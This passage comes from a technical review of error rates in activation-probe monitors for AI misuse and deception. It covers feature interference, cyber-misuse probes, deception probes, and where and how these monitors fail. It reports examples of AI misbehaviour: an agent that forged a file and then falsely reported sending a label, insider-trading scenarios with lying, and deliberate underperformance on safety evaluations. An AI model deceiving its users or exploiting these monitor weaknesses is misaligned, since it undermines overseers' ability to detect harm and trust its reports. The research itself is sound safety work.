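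Features that don't occur together can show the opposite pattern. Olah and colleagues trained a toy model on two sets of 100 features, where features from different sets never occurred together. The weights between the sets varied more than those within a set and included very large negative values. These weights do no harm as long as each input contains features from only one set. If an unusual text combined the sets, features from one could cancel a feature from the other, and a monitor for that feature would miss it.

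### What this means for a fraud monitor

A text about preventing fraud mentions bank accounts, forged invoices and stolen identities, just as a fraudulent text does. If the features for these topics overlap positively with the feature for fraud, they raise the monitor's reading in both kinds of text. The following calculation does not come from a published source. Suppose that six related features each have an overlap of 0.05 with the monitored feature, so they add 0.3 to the reading when all of them are active. Suppose also that every text has 100 unrelated active features in 4,096 dimensions.

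| Text | Mean reading | Error rate, threshold 0.5 | Error rate, threshold 0.65 | Error rate, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, unrelated topic | 0 | 0.07% | 16 in a million | 2 in 10 million |
| Harmless, fraud prevention | 0.3 | 10% | 1.3% | 0.07% |
| Fraud in its usual context | 1.3 | 2 in 10 million | 16 in a million | 0.07% |
| Fraud in an unusual context | 1 | 0.07% | 1.3% | 10% |

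Overlaps of 0.05 are only about three times the typical random value, but because they all have the same sign, they raise the false alarm rate on text about fraud prevention from 0.07% to 10%. Raising the threshold reduces these false alarms but makes the monitor miss fraud in unusual contexts. A test set of random harmless text and typical fraud would reveal neither problem.

Training can make this much worse. Suppose the training set contains typical fraud and random harmless text, and the probe's vector is the difference between the two class averages. If the six related features are perpendicular to one another, they contribute more to this difference than the fraud feature. With the threshold midway between the two training classes, the probe detects the topic rather than fraud itself, flagging virtually every text about fraud prevention and missing virtually every fraud in an unusual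 context.

Adding harmless texts about fraud prevention to the training set can solve the problem in this example. A probe perpendicular to all six related features removes the shift and loses less than 1% of its separation. Because better data can remove these errors, they are not part of the error floor.

The remedy works only if the model represents fraud with its own direction. Prieto and colleagues found that even words the network recovered badly were in the right cluster, with medical words near other medical words. The network had learned roughly where to place these words without representing them separately from their neighbours. If a language model stores a harmful concept this way, a linear probe cannot reliably distinguish it from related harmless concepts, however much training data is used.

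### Curved features and properties with many forms

The fourth premise is that the monitored property is a single direction. Shi and colleagues review evidence that some concepts in language models span several dimensions or vary along curves. The days of the week and the months, for example, form circles. Vompa argues that a single value such as Monday is still a point that a linear probe can separate from the others, but the margin may be narrow.

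If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, a probe for Monday reads 1 for Monday and 0.62 for the days on either side. With 100 unrelated active features in 4,096 dimensions and a threshold midway between these values, the probe flags a neighbouring day 11% of the time. For twelve months on a circle, the rate is 33%. The rates may be lower in real models, since even in the small autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues the days and months had structure beyond two dimensions.

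A linear probe does worse if every point on the circle is harmful and the harmless activations lie at the centre. Without noise, a probe with a threshold of 0.5 detects only a third of the circle. Lowering the threshold below zero would catch more of the circle but also flag most harmless inputs. A nonlinear monitor could instead measure the activation's distance from the centre in the plane of the circle. With the same 100 unrelated features, a distance threshold of 0.5 gives a false alarm rate of 0.6% and very few misses.

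Some continuous quantities cause no trouble. Prieto and colleagues distinguish features that mark whether something is present from features that encode a value, such as a city's latitude. In a small network that judged the relative positions of cities, linear probes almost perfectly recovered the coordinates of cities they had not seen during training. If a model stored a quantity such as degree of risk in this way, a linear probe would be a suitable monitor for it.

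Deception may not be a single feature. White lies, false claims about completed work and hidden motives could each have their own direction. Suppose ten such forms have perpendicular directions, each deceptive text shows one of them, and 100 unrelated features are active. A linear probe that weights all ten forms equally has a separation of 2.0, compared with 6.4 for a probe of a single form. With its threshold midway, the equally weighted probe has false alarm and miss rates of about 16% each. If each form instead has its own probe and any score above 0.5 raises an alarm, the ten probes together have a false alarm rate of about 0.7% and miss fewer than 0.1% of deceptive texts.

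If harmful texts usually show all ten properties at once, the signals add up instead, and the same linear probe has a separation of 20. A "harmful cyber request" may be easy to detect because it combines many features that seldom occur together in harmless text. The error rate for a property that consists of many features can therefore be much higher or much lower than the formula for one feature predicts.

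### Whether training protects the monitored feature

Models seem to favour some features over others. In the toy model of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, frequent features had longer vectors and overlapped little, while rare features overlapped more. The favoured group contained about d²/2 features, where d is the number of dimensions, or 8.4 million for 4,096 dimensions. In one of Prieto and colleagues' word networks, which had 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover only the 522 most frequent of the words stored in superposition. Another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder.

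Frequency alone would put monitored properties at a disadvantage, since fraud and deception are rarer than ordinary topics. Safety training might outweigh this, but these experiments included none, so they can't show which effect is stronger.

Developers might also be able to reduce the overlap between features deliberately. Miller and colleagues inserted an autoencoder with 65,536 learned features into the middle of Gemma 2 2B and fine-tuned the model around it. They compared versions with different penalties on overlap. The overlaps were largest without a penalty, so the features did not become perpendicular on their own. A stronger penalty reduced the overlaps without a significant loss of accuracy on school mathematics problems. They wanted to edit one feature without disturbing others and did not test any monitors, but smaller overlaps should help monitors too.

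### Inputs that someone chooses

Stevinson and colleagues note that sparsity keeps interference manageable on natural inputs, but that an adversary can combine features in ways natural data never does. If k features each have an overlap of 1/√d with the monitored feature, all with the same sign, the interference is k/√d instead of about √(k/d). For 100 features in 4,096 dimensions, this is 1.56 instead of 0.16, so the worst-case bounds become relevant. An attacker would still need to find text that produces the right combination. Stevinson and colleagues tested small networks and image classifiers, so the size of the effect in language models is uncertain.

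### How each failure changes the predicted error

Only the second assumption clearly holds. The others hold in part or remain uncertain, and their failures do not all change the error in the same direction.

| Assumption | Evidence from trained models | Effect on the predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Features add linearly | Roughly true, with an unexplained remainder | Higher, as if more features were active |
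| 2. Features outnumber dimensions | True | Almost none for one monitor, whatever the exact number |
| 3. Several unrelated features are active | Several are active, but many are related | Higher on related harmless text and on harm in unusual contexts; lower on harm in its usual context |
| 4. The property is one feature, and the monitor reads it linearly | False for some concepts and doubtful for deception | Higher for linear probes if the property takes separate forms; lower if many signs of it occur together |
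| 5. Training has not protected the feature | Unknown for harmful properties | Lower if the model or developer protects the feature; higher if the model treats it as rare |
| Directions are random | True on average, false for some pairs | Higher for a monitor whose feature has a close neighbour with a different meaning |
| Active features have equal strength | False | Higher for weak targets, lower for prominent ones |
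| Nobody chooses the input | False under attack | Higher, with interference growing in proportion to k instead of √k |

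## Measured error rates of misuse monitors

The false alarm rate of a misuse monitor depends heavily on the harmless text used to measure it. At the same threshold, a probe from Reflection AI flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions, 5.4% of the harmless cases in its main test set, and 19% of the harmless cases from one supplier of difficult examples. The probe and the feature directions were the same each time, so the differences come from the text.

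### Reflection AI's cyber probe

The Iris Cyber Probe (ICP), a monitor developed by Alfano and colleagues, reads the 5,120-dimensional activation at one layer of Reflection AI's language model Beam. A small nonlinear network condenses each activation into 64 numbers. A recurrent network combines these with a memory of earlier tokens to give each token a harm score.

The test data are traces of AI agents at work, taken from real deployments, a synthetic campaign and outside vendors. A language model divided the traces into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation, and labelled each chunk harmful or harmless. The test set has 6,282 traces, with 25,004 harmful chunks and 91,585 harmless ones. A trace counts as harmful if it contains at least one harmful chunk.

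The researchers calibrated the probe on separate validation traces, 3,846 of them harmless. They chose one setting that flagged at most 1% of the harmless traces and another that flagged at most 5%, then kept both fixed in all the tests.

| Test cases | Unit | 1% setting: false alarms / recall | 5% setting: false alarms / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent traces | chunk | 1.6% / 65.0% | 10.8% / 93.1% |
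| Agent traces | trace | 0.98% / 80.2% | 5.4% / 94.1% |
| Ordinary coding | session | 0.09% / no harmful cases | 0.56% / no harmful cases |
| Isolated security requests | request | 2.0% / 67.6% | 5.7% / 78.7% |

In the paper's main result, which combines two units, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful *chunks* and flagged 5.44% of harmless *traces*. At the same setting, it flagged 10.8% of harmless chunks.

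The false alarm rate is higher per chunk than per trace, even though a trace contains many chunks, because the chunk rate also counts harmless chunks in harmful traces. The probe flagged 21.0% of these chunks, but only 0.80% of the chunks in wholly harmless traces. These figures imply that about 96% of the false alarms on chunks occurred in harmful traces.

False alarms also cluster within harmless traces, which have about 13 labelled chunks each. If errors were independent, a rate of 0.80% per chunk would lead the probe to flag about 10% of these traces. It flagged 5.4%, with an average of about two false alarms per flagged trace.

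Recall per trace can make a monitor seem better at finding harm than it is. Of the 2,828 harmful traces, the probe missed 168. In another 279, it first flagged text labelled harmless, before the first harmful chunk. In 795, its first flag came only after that chunk. Early and late flags may not matter to an operator who reviews whole traces, but they do matter to one who wants to interrupt the model at the right moment.

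The choice of training labels involves the same trade-off. Alfano and colleagues compared probes trained on chunk labels with probes trained on one label per trace. They measured performance with a partial AUROC, which covers only false positive rates up to 10% and is scaled so that chance is 0.5. In one matched pair, the probe trained on trace labels was slightly better at detecting harmful traces (0.958 against 0.947) but much worse at detecting harmful requests within them (0.641 against 0.900).

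The probe also did well on 1,282 successful attacks on Beam found by the security company Gray Swan. At the 5% setting, ICP flagged 93% of them by the end of the model's response, but it missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours that Gray Swan tested. The attacks had not been adapted to the probe, so the 93% does not measure recall against someone trying to evade it.

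### Probes at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect cyber misuse in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each probe classifies a whole prompt, which may be a conversation with several turns. The researchers chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted sum of false alarms and misses, with the most weight on false alarms for ordinary prompts.

All the validation prompts were short. The training data also included conversations with several turns, but no long prompts. This helps explain why some of the designs failed on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues write that their work does not fully solve the problems with multi-turn conversations.

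The best probes had about the same weighted error as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro used as text classifiers. Letting Flash decide the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain gave a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. The weighted error is useful for choosing between designs, but it isn't a false alarm rate.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. Retraining the model's final layer as a detector outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size. A later system by Cunningham and colleagues adds a second stage to check the first stage's flags. The first stage flagged 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage confirmed about one in 110 flags. If nearly all the traffic was harmless, these percentages are close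 to false positive rates, but they don't measure recall.

*Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment* (Makelov, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) describes OpenAI's classifiers. According to Alfano and colleagues, these classifiers transform each activation nonlinearly, combine tokens using a form of attention that weights some more than others, and learn from labels for whole turns. Alfano and colleagues trained a probe with similar attention on their own data. At the 5% setting, it detected 93.0% of harmful traces with 6.0% false alarms, close to ICP. It was clearly worse on chunks, with 88.4% recall and 16.7% false alarms. These are not error rates for OpenAI's classifiers, because the probe differs from them in its training labels and in how it combines tokens.

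OpenAI also uses activation probes to look for misbehaviour by its own agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system in which the probes are the first layer, followed by a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes an alternative to probes in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 assesses the safety of each conversation immediately after responding. At a 1% false alarm rate, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful. ICP detected 80% of harmful traces at about the same false alarm rate, but the similarity means little because the data, policies and label sources all differ.

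### Estimates of D and K

Beam's width d is public, so ICP's error rates can be converted to a separation D and an effective number of interfering features, K = d/D². The estimates in this section treat each chunk, trace or request as a single reading from a linear probe, with normal distributions of equal variance for harmful and harmless cases. They do not come from a published source.

| Test cases | D at 1% setting | D at 5% setting | K |
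|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated requests | 2.51 | 2.37 | 810 to 910 |
| Chunks, all sources | 2.53 | 2.72 | 690 to 800 |
| Traces, all sources | 3.18 | 3.17 | 510 |
| Traces, synthetic campaign | 4.27 | 3.98 | 280 to 320 |
| Traces, real deployments | 2.82 | 2.92 | 600 to 640 |
| Traces, from Gray Swan | 2.85 | 2.14 | 630 to 1,120 |
| Traces, from the vendor Handshake | 3.29 | 3.38 | 450 to 470 |

For isolated requests, the AUROC of 0.962 gives a third estimate of D, 2.51. The three estimates agree fairly well, as do the two for all traces, so the normal approximation seems reasonable for both sets. It fits the Gray Swan traces poorly, but their false alarm rate at the 5% setting has a standard error of almost 9 percentage points.

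Most of these values of K are well above the 20 to 328 active features per token that the autoencoder studies reported or assumed. For random interference to be the main cause of error, Beam would need several hundred equally strong features active at once, or a harmful feature that is weak compared with the others.

However, the size of K depends heavily on how the probe combines tokens. A chunk's score is the highest score of any token in it, and the test set has roughly 2,000 tokens per labelled chunk. If all 2,000 readings were independent and only one carried the harmful signal, the chunk error rates at the 5% setting would imply a separation of 5.3 for a single token and a K of 180 instead of 690. Real readings are correlated, and harm usually affects more than one token, so neither figure is reliable.

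For isolated requests, whether random interference could explain the measured false positive rate depends on the number of active features. The following estimates assume a harmless request of 50 tokens with independent interference, and a threshold at which a single harmful reading has the measured recall of 78.7%. With 328 active features, random interference would produce a false alarm on about 4% of such requests, not far from the measured 5.7%. With 122 active features, the rate would be below one in a million. K alone therefore cannot show whether random interference is the main cause.

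A nonlinear probe may remove some interference that would affect a linear one, in which case K understates the interference in the activations. Memory also affects K. Alfano and colleagues tested a nonlinear probe that scores each token separately. Its separation for chunks at the 5% setting was 2.32 (K = 950), compared with 2.72 (K = 690) for ICP.

The Gemini results show how much the design of a probe can change K. Google has not published the width of Gemini 2.5 Flash, so K cannot be calculated, but the ratio of K between two probes on the same model can. On the long prompts, D was about 4.1 for the probe with ten-token windows and at most about 0.4 for the linear probe that averaged over all tokens, so K would differ between them by a factor of more than 80.

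### Interference or difficult text

The differences between sources are more informative than the absolute size of K. Under the random-interference model, the false alarm rate depends on how many features are active and how strong they are, but not on what they mean. For this model to explain the gap between synthetic and deployment traces, real traffic would need about twice as many active features. That is possible, but the simpler explanation is that harmless security work looks more like misuse in real deployments than in synthetic traces.

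The results on ordinary coding support this explanation. ICP flagged 5.44% of harmless test traces but only 0.56% of 3,217 coding sessions. The coding rate was lower even though some sessions had more than a million tokens, while the longest test trace had about 221,000. The difference was also about tenfold at the 1% setting. If random interference is at least as common in coding sessions as in the test traces, it can explain at most about a tenth of the false alarms on the test set.

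This argument covers only *random* interference. Features for network scanning or stolen passwords may overlap with the harmful feature in the same direction, as in the example of the fraud monitor. This kind of interference would be common in harmless security work and rare in ordinary programming, so it could also produce a tenfold difference. The measurements cannot show whether the difference comes from this interference or from a probe that has learned the wrong boundary between defensive and offensive work.

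Interference in Beam's activations does not affect text classifiers, so they provide another comparison. Alfano and colleagues tested three language models as text classifiers with the same policy. On whole traces at the 5% setting, Kimi K3, which had the highest recall of the three, detected 92.6% of harmful cases and flagged 5.9% of harmless ones, compared with 94.1% and 5.4% for ICP. The text classifiers' internal representations may also overlap, but it would be surprising if unrelated interference in two different models led to such similar rates. It is more likely that both had difficulty with the same text or labels.

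The text classifiers did better on easier harmless text. At the 5% setting, they flagged between zero and three of the ordinary coding sessions, while ICP flagged 18. Interference could plausibly explain ICP's extra false alarms, but the comparison is imperfect because the text classifiers judged whole sessions with separately chosen thresholds, while the probe scored every token.

The results for isolated requests were similar. At the 1% setting, ICP flagged 15 of 750 harmless requests, compared with one or two for each text classifier. ICP also had higher recall, 67.6% against 52.7% to 62.2%, so part of the difference in false positives comes from its more sensitive threshold. But all three text classifiers had a higher partial AUROC than ICP over false alarm rates up to 10%.

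### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Some of ICP's measured false positives are probably correct flags. Alfano and colleagues manually inspected flagged chunks that were labeled harmless but came from harmful traces. Many appeared to contain harmful content, but the researchers did not change the labels or results.

Even a moderate number of wrong labels could change these figures substantially. The paper does not report what share of the labels was wrong, but if, for example, half of these flagged chunks were actually harmful, the false alarm rate per chunk at the 5% setting would fall from 10.8% to about 5.9%, and K from 690 to about 520.

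The labelling procedure was supposed to leave ambiguous chunks unlabelled, but it did so for fewer than one in 1,000 requests and model outputs in the test set. The boundary between legitimate and harmful security work is often unclear, so many borderline chunks probably received a definite label. A monitor with a slightly different boundary would then appear to make errors on those chunks.

The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that disagreements occur mostly in less serious cases. At the threshold where self-assessment caught 78% of all potentially harmful conversations, it caught 94% of the high-priority ones. Either ambiguity or a harmful signal that is weaker in less serious cases would produce this pattern.

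### More data and better coverage

More training data would not lower an error floor caused by feature interference. Alfano and colleagues trained probes on between 10 and about one million labelled chunks, and the partial AUROC kept improving without a clear plateau. At 10,000 chunks, ICP's design did about as well as the probe without memory, but it gained more from additional data. Probes trained on smaller datasets therefore still had room to improve before reaching any such floor, but the results do not show how close the probe trained on the most data came to one.

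The coverage of the training data mattered as well as its quantity. One version of ICP learned from about 325,000 chunks, all synthetic, and another learned from about 316,000 chunks that also included deployment and vendor data. On deployment and vendor traces, the partial AUROC was 0.698 for the first version and 0.836 for the second. On synthetic traces, the partial AUROC was only slightly lower for the second version, at 0.930 compared with 0.937. The model's features were the same in both cases, so inadequate coverage caused a large share of the first version's errors.

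Some differences between training and test data had little effect. Probes that learned from traces with simulated tools worked almost as well on traces where the tools actually ran. Switching between direct and adversarial requests also made little difference. Results can therefore transfer well from one kind of synthetic data to another and still overstate how well a probe works on real traffic.

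Training also involves chance. Kramár and colleagues found that probes' performance varied considerably with their random starting values, and that choosing the best probes on validation data also improved test results. If two probes of the same design read the same activations but have different error rates, the worse one has not reached the lowest error rate those activations allow. Trying many starting values takes little compute and can reduce this part of the error.

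### Fixed thresholds after a model update

A probe is specific to one version of a model. Further training can shift the average activation or change the strength or direction of features, while the probe's vector and threshold stay the same. ICP also works only for a specific model.

A small shift in the readings can change both error rates considerably. The table starts from ICP's trace results at the 1% setting and assumes that an update moves all readings, harmful and harmless, by the same amount. The figures are calculated from the normal approximation, not measured from a real update.

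| Shift in standard deviations | False alarm rate per trace | Miss rate per trace |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04% | 56% |
| −0.5 | 0.2% | 36% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 20% |
| +0.5 | 3.3% | 9% |
| +1 | 9% | 3% |

A change of text alone can cause a shift of this size, without an update. By the same approximation, the difference between ICP's false alarm rates on the main test set and on ordinary coding sessions corresponds to a shift of 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations. An update could add to that shift or partly cancel it.

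An upward shift in the monitor's scores soon becomes obvious because the monitor flags more traffic. A downward shift is more dangerous because the monitor misses more harm, while the drop in alarms could look like an improvement. To notice the problem, the operator has to test the updated model on known harmful cases.

A new threshold restores the old error rates if the update only shifts the readings, but if the update rotates the harmful feature's direction, the probe gets worse and the operator has to retrain it. For a linear probe with the same separation, a cosine of 0.9 between the old and new directions would raise the miss rate from 20% to about 30% with the false alarm rate held at 1%. Self-assessment avoids this problem because the updated model judges its own conversations, although its error rates could still change.

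Recorded conversations make recalibration easier. Alfano and colleagues obtained their training activations by running recorded text, including text from other models, through Beam. An operator could likewise run old labelled conversations through an updated model, then recalibrate or retrain the probe on the new activations.

However, the old conversations may not fully represent the new model's behaviour. In one test, Alfano and colleagues trained a probe on Beam's activations for conversations generated by DeepSeek V4.1, and tested it on conversations generated by Beam. Its partial AUROC was 0.897, compared with 0.926 for a probe trained on Beam's own conversations. There was no such loss in the opposite direction. After an update, it is therefore safer to include some conversations generated by the new version.

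## Measured error rates of deception monitors

Deception is harder to label than a request for malware, which a reader can usually judge from the text. Whether a statement is deceptive depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve, and the text seldom shows either. A false statement can be a lie, a mistake or a line of dialogue in a story. Researchers therefore create examples by telling models to lie, giving them roles that call for lying, or training them to deceive. All of these methods can mislabel other behavior as deceptive, which makes the measured error rates hard to interpret.

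### What the labels measure

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve a goal. For example, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice produces falsehoods, but it may only have learned to respond automatically to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything false.

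Role play is another source of doubt. In one scenario from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model plays a secret service agent hiding a possible security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions, as if it were writing fiction. MASK would count the reply as dishonest, although the model may not have meant to mislead anyone.

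Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. They think the prompt had changed the model's belief about itself. If so, the claim was not a lie, and not flagging it would be the correct result for a monitor.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of models trained to deceive and found limited evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said, so their false statements may not be lies. The researchers then trained 13 models and kept only responses whose written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. One of these models believes that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Checking the reasoning makes the labels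 more reliable but limits the tests to lies that some method can already detect.

Some labels are wrong. One common test labels a wrong answer to a question about dangerous biology or computer security as a lie if the model answers correctly in a harmless context. Cooney and colleagues had a model check the questions, and it judged that the answer key was wrong for 20% of them and that another 10% had several correct answers or none. Manual spot checks found a similarly high error rate.

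### The probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues

The best-known deception monitor is a linear probe for the language model Llama 3.3 70B, which Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained it on pairs of short exchanges. In one exchange, the user tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and in the other, a dishonest person. The model's reply is the same fact in both exchanges, so the probe has to learn how the instruction changes the activations. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each reply so that the probe could not use the way the statement ended.

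The tests were more realistic. In one, the model acts as a stock trader and trades on an insider tip against company policy, and then its manager asks whether it had inside information. In another, it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. A third uses short role-playing scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) points out that the probe was trained on data from models instructed to deceive, while some tests involved deception that nobody had asked for.

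The probe built by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 across the test sets. With the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate on ordinary chat, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. They still judged this insufficient as a robust defence against deception. According to *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers study misaligned models, they also acknowledge that their probes may detect topics related to deception rather than deception itself.

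Two later studies repeated the role-playing test on the same model, with different results. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the original recall of 96% only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all the chat responses. When they set the threshold from whole-response scores, recall fell to 73.2%. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports a recall of 86.7% and describes this as matching the original.

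| Test | Recall at the 1% setting | D | K for d = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, all test sets | 95% to 99% | 4.0 to 4.7 | 380 to 520 |
| Role-playing, repeated in the study of censored models | 86.7% | 3.4 | 690 |
| Role-playing, threshold set from whole responses by Cooney and colleagues | 73.2% | 2.9 | 940 |

The values of D and K do not come from a published source. They are based on K = d/D² and assume normally distributed readings with equal spread. Under the same assumptions, the threshold that caught 96% of the deceptive responses would have flagged about 12% of ordinary chat responses instead of 1%.

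Ordinary chat is also an easy comparison. In the study of censored models, the AUROC on the role-playing test was 0.963, which corresponds to a D of only 2.5. This AUROC compares deceptive role play with honest role play, while the threshold is set on chat. If the normal approximation holds, a threshold that flags 1% of chat would flag about 8% of honest role play.

### Whether interference could cause these errors

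The original study reported that its probe missed 1% to 5% of deceptive responses. The following estimates, which do not come from a published source, suggest that random interference alone is unlikely to explain these misses. The autoencoder studies discussed earlier reported or assumed between 20 and 328 active features per token. With 328 equally strong features in 8,192 dimensions, random interference would make the probe miss about 0.4% of deceptive responses at a 1% false alarm rate. With 122 active features, it would make the probe miss only about two in a billion.

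These figures assume that interference stays the same throughout a response. The probe averages over tokens, so any interference that changes between tokens partly cancels, and interference would need more active features to explain the original results. If a response has 50 tokens and the interference in any two has a correlation of 0.5, it would need about 740 to 1,020 active features per token.

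Interference could still contribute if the probe's vector is a poor match for the relevant feature. With a cosine of 0.5 between them, 100 active features are enough to produce a K of 400. A better vector would then remove most of the errors without changing how the model stores its features. Wrong labels could also account for every miss in the original results, if 1% to 5% of the responses labelled deceptive were actually honest.

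### False alarms on harder text

The study of censored models tested probes on answers that two Chinese models gave about subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Falun Gong. The researchers did not tell the models to lie, and they labelled the answers by comparing them with a list of checked facts. They trained the probes much as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did and set the thresholds for a 1% false positive rate on ordinary chat.

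| Model | Untruthful answers flagged | Truthful answers flagged | K, compared with chat | K, compared with truthful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 85.7% | 43.0% | 450 | 3,300 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.7% | 3.2% | 520 | 750 |

For Qwen3-32B, the false alarm rate was 43 times the intended rate. The calculated K rises from 450 to 3,300, although the probe, the threshold and the untruthful answers are the same. Text about Tiananmen Square is unlikely to activate seven times as many features as ordinary chat. A simpler explanation is that the subject raises all the probe's scores. Under the normal approximation, the average truthful answer scores about 2.1 standard deviations higher than the average chat response. Either features that correlate with the subject or a probe that has learned the wrong concept could cause this shift.

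Asking Qwen3-32B itself whether an answer was accurate worked better. This method flagged 80.9% of untruthful answers and 8.3% of truthful ones. With the smaller model, it flagged 29% of truthful answers, far more than the probe did, though the uncertainty was large.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan et al., 2026) compares what an agent tells the user with a record of what it did, which avoids the question of intent. The agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps, under pressures such as a corrupted file or an order from a supposed superior. One agent could not forward an unreadable return label, so it wrote its own text file under the original filename and reported that it had sent the label. A language model judged whether each report was misleading.

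The researchers then ran transcripts from Gemini agents through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. The probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive runs and 295 others. It caught 7 of the 37 deceptive runs at a false alarm rate of 1% per neutral turn, 21 at 2%, and all 37 at 5%.

If scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.979 would imply a recall of about 71% at 1% false alarms, not 19%. The AUROC is per run and the false alarm rate is per turn, but using the same unit for both would make the result worse. Runs averaged 16 turns, so a 1% false alarm rate per turn could mean alarms on about 15% of honest runs if errors were independent across turns. The probe also cannot measure Gemini's intentions, because it uses activations from another model that only processes the transcript.

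Cooney and colleagues found the sharpest drop in performance on models trained to lie. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' monitor design had a median balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of honest responses left unflagged) of 0.85 when a prompt made models lie, but 0.52 on models trained to lie. If the false alarm rate stayed at 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean a recall of about 5%. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the drop in balanced accuracy came from a threshold that no longer suited the monitor's scores.

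Training may not be the main reason for the drop. The same probe design did poorly on a model that was prompted, without any training, to hide its belief about the user's gender. A second probe, which reads the activation when the model answers "did you lie?", did well on the prompted version but worse on the trained one.

### Different lies need different probes

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. The result for instructions was almost the same on Llama 3.3 70B.

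They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The standard instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe reached 0.721, and choosing the best of the 16 for each dataset gave 0.797. The last figure is somewhat optimistic because they used the test results to choose the probe. Even an AUROC of 0.797 would mean catching only about 12% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate, under the normal approximation.

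On synthetic examples whose type of deception was known in advance, the probe matched to that type beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases. These results are evidence against a single deception direction, but they don't imply 16 separate ones. The scores of the 16 probes fell into four groups. In one group of six, including the probes for evasion, forgery and white lies, the correlations were between 0.84 and 0.97. If each group had its own perpendicular direction, a linear probe that weighted the four directions equally would have half the separation of a matched probe, and its K would be four times as large.

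The same study gives strong evidence that interference was not the main limit on the probes' performance. When the researchers trained and tested a linear probe on different parts of the same dataset, its AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The model's features and their overlaps were unchanged, yet these probes separated the labels far better than the standard probe did. Some of this success may come from quirks of each dataset, such as a recurring phrase, rather than from a representation of deception.

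*Beyond Liars' Bench* reports a similar gap in Mistral Small 3.1. For lies about a user's gender, a probe trained on other kinds of lies had an AUROC of 0.40 or 0.56, depending on the layer. A probe trained on part of the gender dataset, using activations from a follow-up question, had an AUROC of 1.00. The follow-up probe did worst, at 0.75 to 0.82, on the dataset that uses the dangerous-knowledge questions whose answer key Cooney and colleagues found unreliable.

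Several studies suggest that standard probes detect something other than deception. Natarajan and colleagues describe a scenario in which the model is a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer about a safety problem as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may flag honest answers when the model's role calls for a lie.

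von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this kind of confusion directly. They asked Llama 3.3 70B for a sum in square brackets and compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets with a wrong answer in the right ones. The probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues usually rated the wrong answer as more honest, with an AUROC of 0.170. Nearly all the other probes they tested also did worse than chance.

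The researchers also had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. The probe had an AUROC of 0.862 when the truthful answers came from an ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character. Its AUROC fell to 0.438 when both kinds of answer followed the same character prompt. A new probe, trained partly on questions with an instruction to answer falsely, scored 0.976 on the same test. The new probe was also linear, so most of the old probe's errors cannot be part of the error floor for linear probes.

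*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains why ordinary training data cannot prevent this confusion. If the true answer is also the answer the task calls for in every training example, a probe for truth and a probe for the expected answer fit the data equally well, and more examples of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

### The case for white-box detectors and the case for doubt

The Deception Team at the research organisation FAR.AI makes the optimistic case for white-box tools, which read a model's internal state, in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026). A model can learn to deny misbehaviour by reflex, but it probably needs a strong internal representation of the truth it is hiding to deceive only when it will not be caught and to keep its story consistent. A probe can use that representation without a second model that is both trustworthy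 and as capable as the first. A linear probe also has no goals, so the monitored model cannot persuade it to collude.

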